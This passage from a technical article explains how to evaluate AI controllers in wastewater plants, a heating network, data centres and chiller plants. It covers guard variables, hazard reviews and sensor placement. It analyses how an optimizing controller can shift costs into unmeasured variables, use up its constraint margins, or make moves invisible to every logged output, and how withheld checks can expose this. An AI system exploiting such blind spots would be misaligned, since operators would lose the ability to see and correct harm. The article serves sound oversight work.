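Those interruptions could distort the result, because if people step in when the plant is in trouble, the hours left to the AI are easier than average. Plant managers had withdrawn their permission in 46% of the hours without AI control, and Purecontrol's own staff had taken over in another 24%. Abitbol and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the weeks in which people had intervened heavily, and the saving was still 4.4%.

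Laboratory results for the treated water suggest that the controller did not save electricity by treating the water less. Under AI control, nitrate was 0.51 mg per litre lower (from a baseline of 1.97) and ammonium 0.29 mg per litre lower (from 1.73), while phosphate did not change significantly. The odds of meeting the ammonium limit rose by about 79%. Staff took these samples by hand, so an error in an online probe would not have carried over into the results. However, the results are not fully independent of the controller, because it uses manual measurements as inputs. The required interval between tests was also up to ten days, so short peaks could have been missed.

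The servers that run the AI also use electricity, so the study estimated an upper bound on their consumption from Purecontrol's own power monitoring. That bound was less than 1% of the savings.

This otherwise careful list omits nitrous oxide. The paper reports a 6% fall in carbon emissions, but it calculates that figure by multiplying each hour's electricity use by the French grid's emissions per unit of electricity. The improvement in water quality doesn't show whether nitrous oxide emissions rose or fell. Most of the nitrogen removed from the water goes into the air, and a water sample cannot show whether it left as harmless nitrogen gas or as nitrous oxide.

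That measurement matters because the AI controller could have either raised or lowered nitrous oxide emissions. When ammonium in the tanks was high, the controller let the redox potential fall, which indicates less oxygen. This improved nitrate removal. But by Purecontrol's own account, bacteria release nitrous oxide under stress, and a heavy load combined with little oxygen resembles that stress. The experience of Duan and colleagues shows that less oxygen could equally have reduced emissions.

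The average plant saved 607 kilowatt-hours a week, worth 22.8 kg of CO₂-equivalent, and an extra 83 grams of nitrous oxide a week would cancel that. Purecontrol says its system avoids 1.25 kg of the gas a day on one treatment line at Saint-Erblon, near Rennes, about half of the line's emissions, which implies that the line previously emitted around 17.5 kg a week. If emissions scale with plant capacity, a rise of roughly 1% in nitrous oxide would cancel the average plant's climate benefit from saving electricity, and a fall of 1% would double it. The electricity and cost savings are well supported, but it remains unclear whether total greenhouse gas emissions rose or fell.

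### The nitrous oxide claim at Rennes

Purecontrol's system also controls aeration at Beaurade, the main treatment plant of Rennes. This trial did include nitrous oxide, combining Purecontrol's controller with Cobalt Water Global's model of the gas. Isle Utilities' *Real-Time N₂O Control Helps Utilities Reduce Wastewater Climate Emissions* reports electricity savings of about 20% and nearly 25,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent "avoided during the trial". Isle supported the trial through a scheme that lends money to technology vendors, and it assessed the vendor's end report. Both figures are therefore company claims that a third party has reviewed, and Isle does not mention taking its own measurements.

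Beaurade's sensors measured only part of what the claim covers. According to Isle Utilities, probes in the aeration lanes continuously recorded dissolved nitrous oxide, and their readings fed a predictive model trained on the site's conditions. These probes measure how much gas is in the water. Finding how much escapes requires calculating the transfer to the air or capturing the gas above the surface, and neither Isle account mentions capture. Finding how much was avoided also requires estimating what the plant would have emitted under the old control. The 25,000 tonnes are best read as a model estimate based partly on measurements. Elsewhere, estimates may rely less on measurement. Purecontrol's *Reduction of N₂O emissions in wastewater treatment plants* describes the nitrous oxide module as a model built from operating data, to which a customer can add a measurement campaign.

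The same model of the gas guides the controller, so the model is a weak check on the result, because the controller will tend to drift to wherever the model underestimates emissions. At the plant where Duan and colleagues worked, by contrast, a model predicted an emission factor of 0.55% before the change, and monitoring afterwards gave 0.58%.

A rough calculation can test the claimed reduction of 25,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. Electricity can account for almost none of it, since Purecontrol (2025) puts the yearly electricity saving at Rennes at 1,200 megawatt-hours and 41 tonnes of CO₂. With Isle's factor of 275, 25,000 tonnes correspond to about 91 tonnes of nitrous oxide. Nitrogen makes up 28/44 of that mass, so the plant would have kept about 58 tonnes of nitrogen from escaping as nitrous oxide.

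How much nitrogen reaches Beaurade? Rennes Métropole's *Rapport sur le prix et la qualité du service d'assainissement* for 2022 gives an average of 76.13 mg per litre in the plant's inflow. It gives 24 million cubic metres for all 25 of the area's plants together. Even if every drop had gone through Beaurade, the load would have been

$$24 \times 10^6\ \text{m}^3 \times 76.13\ \text{g/m}^3 \approx 1{,}830\ \text{tonnes of nitrogen a year.}$$

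The published accounts of the trial don't give its length. If the 25,000 tonnes refer to one year, the avoided gas alone would contain at least 3.2% of the incoming nitrogen. If the controller also halved emissions, as Purecontrol claims for the line at Saint-Erblon, the plant would have been losing more than 6% of its incoming nitrogen beforehand. If the tonnes were spread over two years, the avoided share would still be 1.6%, nearly twice what Duan and colleagues' plant emitted before any mitigation.

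Emission factors vary widely. *Mesure in situ des émissions de N2O*, by Bollon, Filali and colleagues, estimated a factor of 2.11% of incoming nitrogen from a winter campaign at a plant with a different technology, biofiltration. A plant with unusually high emissions could therefore avoid a lot, but Purecontrol's figure for Saint-Erblon is hard to reconcile with the claim. Saint-Erblon serves 50,000 people, and the figure is 137 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year. Scaled to Beaurade's capacity of 360,000, that is about 1,000 tonnes a year. The Saint-Erblon figure covers only the line with instruments, but a few more lines would not explain a 25-fold gap.

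One possible explanation is a unit error. Twenty-five thousand *kilograms* would be 25 tonnes, in the same range as the electricity-related savings Purecontrol has claimed for Rennes. This is a guess. The trial's end report could settle the question if it includes the measured concentrations, the transfer calculation and the assumed baseline.

Purecontrol (2023) already credited its system with an electricity saving of nearly 20% at the Rennes plants in January 2023, before control of nitrous oxide had started. Rennes Métropole dates the start of that control at Beaurade to April 2024, in the 2024 edition of its annual report. The 20% may therefore describe the older, energy-only controller. Saving electricity and reducing nitrous oxide can conflict. Isle describes separate economic and environmental modes, and Purecontrol says that reducing nitrous oxide can require more electricity, for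 which the Rennes system has an allowance of up to 10%. The largest electricity saving and the largest gas reduction may not have occurred in the same hours.

On the French grid, the allowance is worthwhile if the gas reduction is real. Purecontrol's figures imply that Saint-Erblon uses about 4,200 kilowatt-hours a day. Using ten per cent more would add about 13 kg of CO₂-equivalent, while the gas reduction would avoid 375 kg. A controller rewarded only for saving electricity would avoid the extra use, even if it lowered total emissions.

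### Five metrics at the Darmstadt heating network

The most complete set of guard variables comes from a trial with a disappointing result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports on a heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt's research factory. Two gas-fired units produce both heat and electricity, a boiler produces only heat, and a storage tank lets the plant shift production to hours when its electricity is worth more. The network must supply water at 70 °C when the factory is producing and at 55 °C when the network is only heating the building.

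The reinforcement-learning controller learned in a simulation of the plant. Every three minutes, it chose which units to run and whether to charge or discharge the storage tank. Its reward combined the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for missing the target temperature, starting a unit and running it too briefly. The plant's control system switched back to the old rules whenever the buffer tank left its permitted temperature range.

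The researchers scored both controllers on five metrics, over 90 simulated days and 3 days in the real plant:

| Metric | Simulation: rules | Simulation: AI | Real plant: rules | Real plant: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply-temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean unit runtime (h), longer is better | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
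| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the AI controller improved four of five metrics, cutting operating costs by 18% and improving supply, efficiency and emissions. The fifth metric, the average engine run between a start and a stop, fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4. That means about 23 starts per hundred running hours instead of 6. Each start wears the engine, so at least part of the cost saving is offset by added wear.

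The manufacturer asks for an average runtime of at least 3 hours, and the software prevented shorter runs of the two combined units, so no limit was broken and a pass-or-fail record would have shown no change. The objective did include wear, because the reward penalised starts. If the penalty was lower than the real cost of a start, wear was misweighted, but Lademann and colleagues note that operators cannot easily express wear in money.

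Results differed in the real plant, where the AI controller cost slightly more than the rules and used energy less efficiently. By the study's measure, it left the supply water 3.5 K short of its target, compared with 1.1 K under the rules. Runtime hardly differed. The AI did better only on CO₂, by about 1%, so anyone using that as the headline metric could have reported a small success while the network was failing at its main task.

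Here the controller mostly did its job badly, since even its own total reward was worse than under the rules (−297 against −95). Lademann and colleagues point to the gap between simulation and reality. Although they had calibrated the simulation on plant data, it missed total electricity by 6% and gas by 5% in a two-day check. Several of its parameters had also ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which suggests that the model did not quite fit.

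Different guard variables revealed problems in simulation and in the real plant. The simulation predicted more engine wear, but wear barely changed in the real plant. It did not predict the shortfall in water temperature that occurred there. A team that chose its measurements from the simulated results alone would have monitored the engines and might have missed the temperature shortfall.

In both settings, the controller kept the storage tank constantly active, often switching it between charging and discharging, while the second combined unit stood idle. If the runtime average covers only the heat-producing units, it leaves out the extra switching of the storage equipment. The idle unit does not lower the average either.

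The controller read the storage temperatures, and the researchers judged the supply by one of them, so a faulty probe could have affected both the control and the evaluation. The controller did not read gas and electricity consumption, which makes the cost figure harder for it to distort. Three days is very little data, especially as the two controllers started with different amounts of heat in storage, and a difference of 0.3 cents could easily be chance. The larger shortfall is stronger evidence, but it also comes from a single short comparison.

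### Data centres, gas, chemicals and cement

Some trials in other industries have run longer, but their published results include fewer guard variables. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) let a learned controller run the air-cooling units of a working data centre. They report savings of 14 to 21% in cooling energy across 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violation of safety or operating limits.

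As at Darmstadt, meeting the limits doesn't show how far conditions moved within them. The likely side effect here is warmer air, which can shift energy use from cooling to computing, because server fans speed up when the incoming air gets warmer and their electricity counts as computing. In an invented example, a site uses 300 kW for cooling and 1,000 kW for servers. A new controller reduces cooling to 250 kW, but the server fans draw an extra 30 kW, so the site saves only 20 kW instead of 50. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy would look even better, since the extra fan power increases the denominator. There is no sign that this happened in the trial, but metering the servers alongside the cooling units would show whether it did.

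Aramco, which operates the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and the automation company Yokogawa say that AI agents have reduced the plant's use of amine, steam and electricity. Both companies have an interest in the result. Amine is a liquid that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas, and steam drives these out so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Using less amine and steam is a real saving only if the treated gas stays as clean as before, so the amount of hydrogen sulphide left in the gas matters as much as the amount of steam used.

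The chemical company Evonik uses a model differently in its C4 units, which process hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms: the model gives advice and operators decide whether to follow it. Operators can reject advice that would save energy at the expense of something they know about but the model doesn't include. Any result would therefore reflect their judgment as well as the model's advice, and would not show what happens when the advice goes straight to the valves. Logging the rejected advice, with the operators' reasons, would be an easy way to find candidate guard variables.

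*Can AI be energy positive in cement manufacturing?* (Zuberi and colleagues, 2026) combines a simplified calculation framework with a case study. Abitbol and colleagues cite it among assessments of AI's potential, separately from studies that provide causal evidence. Its modelled savings are not live-trial results. A calculation cannot show whether those savings worsen something it leaves out, such as the quality of the finished cement or wear on the kiln.

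### The trials side by side

The table covers trials in which an AI system acted on the plant itself. "Not reported" means the information is missing from the published account, though the operator may well have measured it. "Not established" marks details that remain uncertain.

| Trial | Headline metric | Guard variables reported | Independent channel | Duration | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
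| Veolia treatment plants (Abitbol and colleagues) | Electricity: 5.4% lower with full-time AI | Nitrate, ammonium and phosphate in treated water; redox potential; the AI's own electricity | Partial: manual water samples, which the AI also uses | First ten weeks of AI control; data from 2022 to 2025 | Academic economists, with vendor and operator data |
| Beaurade, Rennes | Electricity: about 20% lower; nearly 25,000 t CO₂-equivalent avoided (company claims) | Dissolved nitrous oxide; water quality said to stay within limits | Not reported; a model estimated the emissions | Not reported | Vendor, reviewed by Isle Utilities |
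| Saint-Erblon, near Rennes | Nitrous oxide: about 50% lower on one line (company claim) | None with results; up to 10% more electricity allowed | Not reported | Not reported | Vendor (Purecontrol) |
| Darmstadt heating network (Lademann and colleagues) | Operating cost: 8.6 against 8.3 ct/kWh | Supply temperature, efficiency, runtime, CO₂ | Partial: energy consumption was not among the AI's inputs | 3 days | University researchers |
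| Data centre (Zhan and colleagues) | Cooling energy: 14 to 21% lower | Compliance with safety and operating limits | Not established | 2,000 hours | The developers of the controller |
| Fadhili gas plant | Amine, steam and electricity use: lower (company claim) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Aramco and Yokogawa |

Darmstadt is the only trial in the table with an unfavourable headline result, and its researchers had no product to sell. Companies have little reason to publish a trial that went badly, so the successes in the other rows probably overstate how often AI control works. Guard variables may be reported just as selectively, since a vendor can leave out any that got worse.

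## How to choose the guard variables

A trial team that writes down its guard variables before the AI controller starts cannot quietly drop the ones that get worse. The team also has to limit the number of variables on the list. Islam, Rengaswamy and colleagues point out in *Optimal Sensor Placement for Fault Diagnosis By Using Magnitude Ratio* that measuring every variable in a plant is neither feasible nor necessary. Each extra guard variable also adds another chance of a false alarm. The five steps below start with a wide search and end with a shortlist.

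### Step 1: Draw the boundary

The team first decides whose losses count and how far from the controlled machines to look for them. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in controlled systems, begins similarly. In the *STPA Handbook*, the stakeholders, including users and customers as well as the operator, name the losses they would find unacceptable. At the chiller site with flats and a clinic, the stakeholders would include residents, patients and the maintenance contractor.

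The handbook then recommends drawing the system boundary around the parts that the designers can at least partly control. That boundary suits the design of safeguards, but guard variables need a wider one, because a controller can cause problems in equipment that its designers can't control. One way to find this boundary is to follow every stream that leaves the controlled plant until a change in the stream no longer matters to anyone on the list. In a chiller plant, the chilled water leads to the coils, the fans and the air in the rooms. The electricity supply leads to the peak demand charge, and the cooling towers lead to the water bill and to neighbours who can hear the tower fans.

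The handbook also advises analysts to record any losses they deliberately exclude. If a trial report included such a record, readers would know which losses a favourable verdict does not cover.

### Step 2: Trace every setting to what it can change

Next, the team lists everything the AI can adjust and traces the effects of each setting through the plant. A table with one row per setting and one column per outcome is enough to start with. Each cell holds the direction of the effect, its rough size and its delay. A lower condenser water flow, for example, reduces pump power within minutes and soon makes the chiller work harder. Over months it can also let more dirt settle in the tubes.

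The delays can differ widely within one plant. Luo and colleagues report that a change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. A chiller could switch on or off no more than once every two hours, so the controller had to predict whether the remaining chillers would cope for that long. The order in which the chillers start could change only every few weeks, and the engineers did not let the AI make that decision. Comparing a guard variable day by day would suit changes in water flow but would miss an effect that builds up over weeks.

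The table should include effects that pass through the local control loops. If the AI raises the chilled-water temperature setpoint, the valves at the coils open wider and the pump may speed up, even though the AI sent no instruction to either.

Old plant data may not contain the numbers for the table, because fixed rules hardly vary the settings. Luo and colleagues combined expert knowledge with selected historical data to work out a few dozen relationships that they expected to hold. For example, running a second chiller increased power use at a load of about 200 tons but reduced it at 800 tons. The engineers wanted these relationships to test their learned model, but a trial team could use the same kind of list to find guard variables. Because an effect can change sign with the load, as it does here, one entry per cell may not be enough.

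### Step 3: Add a structured hazard review

Tracing the settings finds only the effects that someone already has in mind. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) prompts people to think of others. The international standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC, 2016) describes the procedure. A group of specialists under a trained leader divides the plant into parts and states what each part should do (its design intent). They combine each property of a part with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late", and discuss what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For example, "late" could prompt them to consider a second chiller starting late on a hot afternoon, which leaves rooms warm and damp. Any consequence that nobody measures becomes a candidate guard variable. The method covers off-specification products and operating problems as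 well as accidents, so it suits the kinds of harm that matter here.

However, a HAZOP study looks for deviations from the design intent, and an AI controller can do damage without deviating from it. For example, supply water at 45 °F instead of 42 °F is still within its limit. The leader should also ask what happens if a property stays at the edge of its permitted range for weeks, or if several properties go to their edges together. A study done before the AI controller was installed may not have considered this, because the plant seldom ran at those edges under the old rules. IEC recommends reviewing existing studies at regular intervals and when the system is enhanced, and installing an AI controller is a good time to do so.

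STPA approaches the plant through its commands and its feedback. After naming the losses and hazards, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what commands each process and what information comes back. They then examine how each command could do harm. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four possibilities:

- a command that safety requires never comes;
- an unsafe command comes;
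- a command comes too early or too late;
- a command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last of these is easy to overlook in a building. An hour of warmer supply water may be harmless, but a week of it lets moisture build up in carpets and walls.

STPA can lead quite directly to guard variables. For every responsibility, the analysts ask what information the responsible person or controller needs and which feedback would provide it. In the handbook's aircraft example, a brake controller has to detect a skid to stop it, so it needs the wheel speeds. In a building, keeping the rooms dry requires measuring their humidity. If the diagram has no feedback arrow for humidity, the analysts have found a measurement gap.

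### Step 4: Ask operators about particular situations

The facility managers in the chiller trials could easily tell whether something was wrong when they looked at a situation. According to Luo and colleagues, the managers found it very difficult to list beforehand all the situations in which something would be wrong. Asking them "What should we measure?" will therefore give an incomplete answer.

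It is better to show operators something concrete, such as a few days of plant data with the settings close to their limits, or the decisions that the AI proposed in shadow mode. The interviewer can ask what the operators would notice first if the plant ran like this for a month. They might mention a change in the sound of a pump, a filter that clogs early, or phone calls from a particular tenant. The team can track these by measuring vibration, the pressure drop across the filter, and the number of complaints.

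Operators may also object to a controller just because it is unfamiliar. Lademann and colleagues warn that even a controller that performs well can run a plant very differently from the old rules, and that operators may be less willing to accept it. So unease alone is weak evidence of harm. It helps to ask operators what they expect to go wrong, because a specific answer can be tested in the trial.

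### Step 5: Rank the candidates

The first four steps usually produce more candidates than a trial can include. The team can compare them by the harm they would reveal, how far the controller can move them, how well an instrument would detect the change, how soon the change appears, and what the measurement costs.

The first three criteria fit into one rough estimate. Let $h$ be the daily cost of each unit by which a variable gets worse, $\Delta$ the most that the controller could worsen it, and $\delta$ the smallest worsening that the trial could detect. If nobody measures the variable, a loss of up to $h\Delta$ a day can go unnoticed. With a measurement, only a loss of up to about $h\delta$ can. The measurement therefore removes up to

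$$h(\Delta - \delta)$$

of possible unnoticed loss, and nothing if $\delta$ is larger than $\Delta$.

Fan energy and chiller starts are two candidate guard variables, compared here using invented figures. Fan energy costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the controller could add 800 kilowatt-hours a day, and the trial can detect an increase of 200. Metering the fans therefore cuts the loss that could go unnoticed from $80 a day to $20, a reduction of $60. Each chiller start causes $15 of wear, the controller could add four starts a day, and the trial can detect an increase of half a start. Counting starts cuts the possible unnoticed loss from $60 a day to $7.50, a reduction of $52.50. The fan meter gives a slightly larger reduction, but the plant already logs its chiller starts, so counting them costs almost nothing and should come first.

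*Development of a Utility Function for Sensor Networks* finds that some faults are more valuable to detect than others, which supports weighting by harm. Legal limits and health risks belong on the list whatever their score, because under the formula, a large enough saving could outweigh them.

If the damage will appear only after the trial, the team has to find an earlier sign of it. For compressor wear, that could be the number of starts. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that some product quality variables are difficult or expensive to measure online, so plants estimate them with soft sensors. Such an estimate arrives quickly, but it is a poor guard variable if it relies on the same measurements as the AI controller. A laboratory result that takes three days comes too late to stop a harmful run, but the team can still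 use it to judge the trial.

### How the chiller trials arrived at their list

Luo and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they compiled such a list, although it contained limits for the controller rather than guard variables. They drew on their earlier work and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers to arrive at 59 constraints on the AI's settings and 24 observation constraints. The managers had never had to express their knowledge in this form, and some of the rules were so complicated that most people would not come up with them in an interview. One observation constraint capped a temperature at a limit that depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager. With plausible values, the limit falls in a straight line as one of the six rises, stays flat beyond either end of that line, and never exceeds a separate ceiling.

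The list was wrong in places, and the engineers worked with Trane during the trials to fix conflicts and relax limits. Sometimes the constraints contradicted one another and left the controller with no permissible setting. Comparing the two controllers also showed that the old controller sometimes did things the AI was not allowed to do. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

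All of these errors made the list too strict. Errors that make it too loose are much harder to notice, because when a limit is missing or too lax, the controller always finds a permissible setting, nothing triggers a fallback, and the energy figure improves. Google and Trane staff could switch the AI off if its decisions made them uncomfortable, but that helps only if they can see the harm. A team that corrects its list only when something goes visibly wrong will therefore tend to loosen it. To counter this, the team could regularly identify the constrained variables that have moved closest to their limits under AI control and ask the managers whether they would accept those values permanently.

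The choice of inputs has a different bias, towards variables that are useful to the model. The engineers chose the controller's 50 inputs, out of 176, because these helped the model predict energy use and the constrained variables and learn how the settings affected them. A good guard variable can be useless for these purposes. The humidity in a distant room, for instance, is little help in predicting how much energy the chillers will use in the next 15 minutes.

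Unless the constraints used some of them, the other 126 measurements would be a convenient place to look for withheld measurements, which the controller neither sees nor is trained on. The sensors are already installed, and past readings may show how the variables behaved under the old rules. But someone would have to check the sensors first, because in the data from the first site the engineers found some that were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings.

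### Moves that leave every logged output unchanged

A long list of measurements can still have a blind spot, and a little algebra shows where. Suppose the AI makes small changes $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ to its $n$ settings. The plant logs $m$ outputs besides the headline metric, and near the current operating point they change by

$$y = Au,$$

where each row of the matrix $A$ holds one output's sensitivities to the settings. If there are more settings than logged outputs ($n > m$), then some joint move $v$, other than zero, satisfies $Av = 0$. Every logged output stays where it was. There are at least $n - m$ independent moves of this kind.

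With three settings and two logged outputs, for example, let

$$y_1 = u_1 + u_2, \qquad y_2 = u_2 + u_3.$$

The move $(1, -1, 1)$ raises the first and third settings by one unit and lowers the second by one. Both outputs change by $1 - 1 = 0$. If the energy saving is $u_1 + u_3$, the move saves two units of energy, so the controller's objective rewards repeating it. Repeated moves like this could cause the harm that the incomplete-objective theorem predicts to build up while the plant's records look steady.

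A guard variable with sensitivities $c$ responds to the move by $c \cdot v$. The table compares three candidates:

| Sensitivities of the guard | Response to $(1, -1, 1)$ | Noise | Response divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | $1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ | any | 0 |
| $(2, 1, 0)$ | $2 - 1 + 0 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(1, -1, 1)$ | $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ | 6 | 0.5 |

The guard with sensitivities $(1, 1, 0)$ repeats the first logged output, so measuring it would add nothing, even with a perfect instrument. The guard $(1, -1, 1)$ has the strongest response, but its noise is twice that response. The guard $(2, 1, 0)$ is the better detector. If the errors of successive readings are independent, averaging $N$ readings divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$. For the response to be three times the noise, the guard $(2, 1, 0)$ needs 9 readings and the guard $(1, -1, 1)$ needs 36.

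The settings themselves are no secret, because the plant can log every instruction from the AI. This makes a cheap check possible. Suppose that, on comparable days, the AI's average settings differ from those of the baseline controller by $(2, -1, 3)$. That difference splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$(2, -1, 3) = 2\,(1, -1, 1) + (0, 1, 1).$$

The logged outputs respond only to the second part of the change. The first part accounts for 12/14, or about 86%, of the change's squared size, so the logged outputs show very little of what the AI has done differently. A team that gets such a result should look for another guard variable. Since the settings have different units, the team would have to scale them before calculating this share, for instance by their permitted ranges.

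The chiller plant had 12 settings and 24 constrained observations, so counting alone does not prove that an unseen move existed. But the number of unseen moves depends on how many different responses the observations have, and several thermometers on the same water loop respond almost identically. If the 24 observations responded to only eight independent combinations of settings, at least four independent moves would remain unseen. The algebra also assumes that settings can change by small amounts, but five of the 12 were whole numbers of machines.

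The sensitivities also hold only near one operating point. They shift with weather and load, and a larger move can affect an output that a small one doesn't. The equation leaves out time, so it would treat an effect that takes a month like one that takes a minute. A response shows that the move affects something, but not whether the effect is bad. The calculation helps find blind spots and rule out useless guard variables, but the case for any particular guard still depends on the losses from the first step.

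### What research on sensor placement adds

Since the 1990s, chemical engineers have studied the related problem of where to put sensors so that faults become visible. Raghuraj, Bhushan and Rengaswamy (1999), in *Locating sensors in complex chemical plants based on fault diagnostic observability criteria*, represent the plant as a graph in which arrows lead from causes to effects. They choose sensors for *observability*, which means that every fault affects at least one sensor, and *resolution*, which means that the readings also identify which fault it is. For guard variables, observability would mean that each displaced cost on the team's list changes at least one of them. Resolution would help the team tell whether damp rooms come from warmer supply water or from a broken valve.

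In *Design of sensor network based on the signed directed graph*, Bhushan and Rengaswamy added a sign to each arrow in the graph to show whether a rise in one variable raises or lowers the next. The table of settings and outcomes from the second step is a simple version of such a graph.

Sensors can fail, so later work also considers reliability. Bhushan and Rengaswamy, in *Lexicographic Optimization Based Sensor Network Design for Robust Fault Diagnosis*, calculate the probability that fault $i$ occurs and nobody detects it:

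$$U_i = f_i \prod_j s_j^{\,d_{ij} x_j}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability of the fault, $x_j$ is the number of sensors on variable $j$, and $s_j$ is the probability that one of them fails. The term $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the fault affects variable $j$ and 0 otherwise. For a fault with a probability of 0.01 and one relevant sensor that fails with a probability of 0.1, $U$ is 0.001. A second such sensor on another affected variable lowers $U$ to 0.0001. A sensor on an unaffected variable does not change $U$, however reliable it is.

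Their method makes the largest $U_i$ as small as possible, then looks for the cheapest way to do so. They applied it to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test case in chemical engineering, with 61 possible measurements and 15 faults. Measuring five variables, at a cost of 2,100 units, reduced the largest $U_i$ to $10^{-5}$. Adding a sixth variable, for another 100 units, kept it there even if two faults with poorly known probabilities were far more common than assumed.

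With a larger budget, the basic method gave two sensors to each of five variables, at a cost of 4,200. A version that favours spreading the sensors covered nine variables for 4,300 and achieved the same worst value, $10^{-8}$. If the graph is wrong about how a fault affects one variable, another variable may still reveal the fault. A trial team knows even less about what its controller will do, so guard variables of different kinds should help it more than many sensors of one kind.

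Bhushan and Rengaswamy acknowledge that the formula leaves out noise, the size of the fault and the time between samples. Islam and colleagues use the size of the response and the time the fault takes to spread, which is closer to the comparison of response and noise above. *Sensor Network Reallocation and Upgrade for Efficient Fault Diagnosis*, by Bhushan, Narasimhan and Rengaswamy, may offer the most practical version, since most trials take place in plants that already have sensors. Its method adds sensors to an existing network or moves the ones already there.

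This research assumes that a fault has the same probability $f_i$ whether or not a sensor is installed to detect it. That assumption works for a pump breakdown but not for AI control. An optimizing controller that must keep some variables within limits will seek savings by changing the others, so harm becomes more likely in the variables without limits. Using a fixed $f_i$ for displaced costs would therefore underestimate the risk from measurement gaps.

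### Objective, constraint or withheld check

For each variable on its list, the team must then decide whether to include it in the objective, make it a constraint, or withhold it from the AI controller and use it only as a check.

Including the variable in the objective works best if everyone agrees on how much weight to give it and the plant can measure it quickly and reliably. Fan energy in the buildings is an easy case, because a kilowatt-hour there costs the same as one in the chiller plant. The controller can then find the best balance between fan energy and chiller plant energy by itself.

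Most other quantities need a weight, and the right one is hard to find. Luo and colleagues considered penalties for breaking limits but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. At Darmstadt, the researchers left the monetary terms of the reward unweighted and weighted the rest, such as temperature deviations and starts, using the old rules' behaviour as a reference. The resulting weights are realistic, but they reflect whatever priorities the old rules had.

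A constraint is suitable if people can name an unacceptable value but not a price, or if no saving would justify crossing the limit. But the controller may use up the whole margin, as Luo and colleagues sometimes saw the AI do with the 45 °F limit on supply water.

A measurement withheld from the controller does not protect the plant while it is running, but it gives better evidence of flaws in the objective. When a variable is part of the objective or a constraint, the controller acts on its readings, so a good reading may mean only that the controller has learned to produce good readings. A controller cannot learn to do this with a measurement it has never had access to.

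Withholding information can make the controller perform worse, though. Lademann and colleagues suspect that their controller failed to exploit changing electricity prices partly because it had no forecasts. The team should therefore withhold measurements of results but give the controller the information it needs to operate. The team should not withhold any variable that could cause serious harm quickly. Such a variable needs a constraint and, if people could get hurt, a safety trip.

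A team can easily overestimate how well it has withheld a measurement. The Darmstadt controller did not read the plant's gas and electricity consumption, but its training reward included the cost of both, so they were not fully withheld. A withheld measurement can also gradually lose its value if engineers look at it after every week of the trial and adjust the controller until it improves, because they are then optimizing for it by hand. The team can prevent this by not looking at a few of the measurements until the trial ends.

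The same quantity can have more than one role if the team uses separate instruments. In the chiller plant, the roles might look like this:

| Candidate guard | What could make it worse | When it shows | Possible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used by the buildings' fans | Warmer chilled water | Minutes | Objective: add it to the plant's energy |
| Chiller starts | Frequent changes in the number of chillers | At once, though the wear takes years | Constraint, with a count for each controller |
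| Room humidity | Warmer chilled water | Hours to days | Constraint in some rooms, withheld loggers in others |
| Fouling of condenser tubes | Lower condenser water flow | Months | Withheld inspection |
| Noise of tower fans near the flats | Colder condenser water, which needs more fan power | Minutes | Withheld at first, constraint if residents complain |

### The objection that no list is complete

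Guard variables are worth choosing carefully even though the controller will find a quantity that nobody thought of. The managers in the chiller trials could not list every bad state, and neither hazard method guarantees a complete list. IEC claims only that guide words improve the chances of a complete study, and the *STPA Handbook* says later steps will probably uncover hazards that the first list missed.

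A team can reduce the danger from quantities it has not thought of by including broad measurements, which respond to many kinds of harm without anyone having to name them. An electricity meter for the whole site registers extra consumption by any machine there, and a count of complaints picks up draughts, smells and noise. However, broad measurements are noisy, so they hide small effects.

The team can also restrict the controller. In the example with three settings, suppose it fixes the first one. Then $u_1 = 0$, so an unchanged $y_1$ requires $u_2 = 0$, and an unchanged $y_2$ requires $u_3 = 0$. Any move the controller makes therefore changes $y_1$ or $y_2$. Fixing a setting works as well as adding a sensor here, but it gives up whatever that setting could have saved. That may well be worthwhile early in a trial, when nobody knows what the controller will do.

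The team can also use the managers' ability to recognise a bad state by picking half-hours of AI control at random and showing the managers everything it recorded about them. If the managers review 60 half-hours and find nothing wrong, the team can be 95% confident that they would object to fewer than about 5% of all half-hours. This assumes that the samples are independent, and it covers only problems that the managers can recognise from the records. A visit to the plant at a random time would show them more.

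When a new concern comes up during the trial, the team should add it to the list with the date and the reason. If someone noticed it while looking through the trial data, those data are poor evidence for it, because anyone who searches long enough will find something that got worse. Measurements taken after that date are a fairer test.

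## How sensor errors become gains for an optimizer

A trial team can choose sensible guard variables and still get a wrong answer, because its instruments have errors. Under fixed rules, many of these errors do no harm. Suppose a flow meter reads correctly at 1,200 gallons per minute and 5% too high at 600. If the plant runs at 1,200 under the old rules, the error never affects the records. If it runs at 600, the records make performance look slightly too good, but by the same amount each month, so comparisons over time are still fair.

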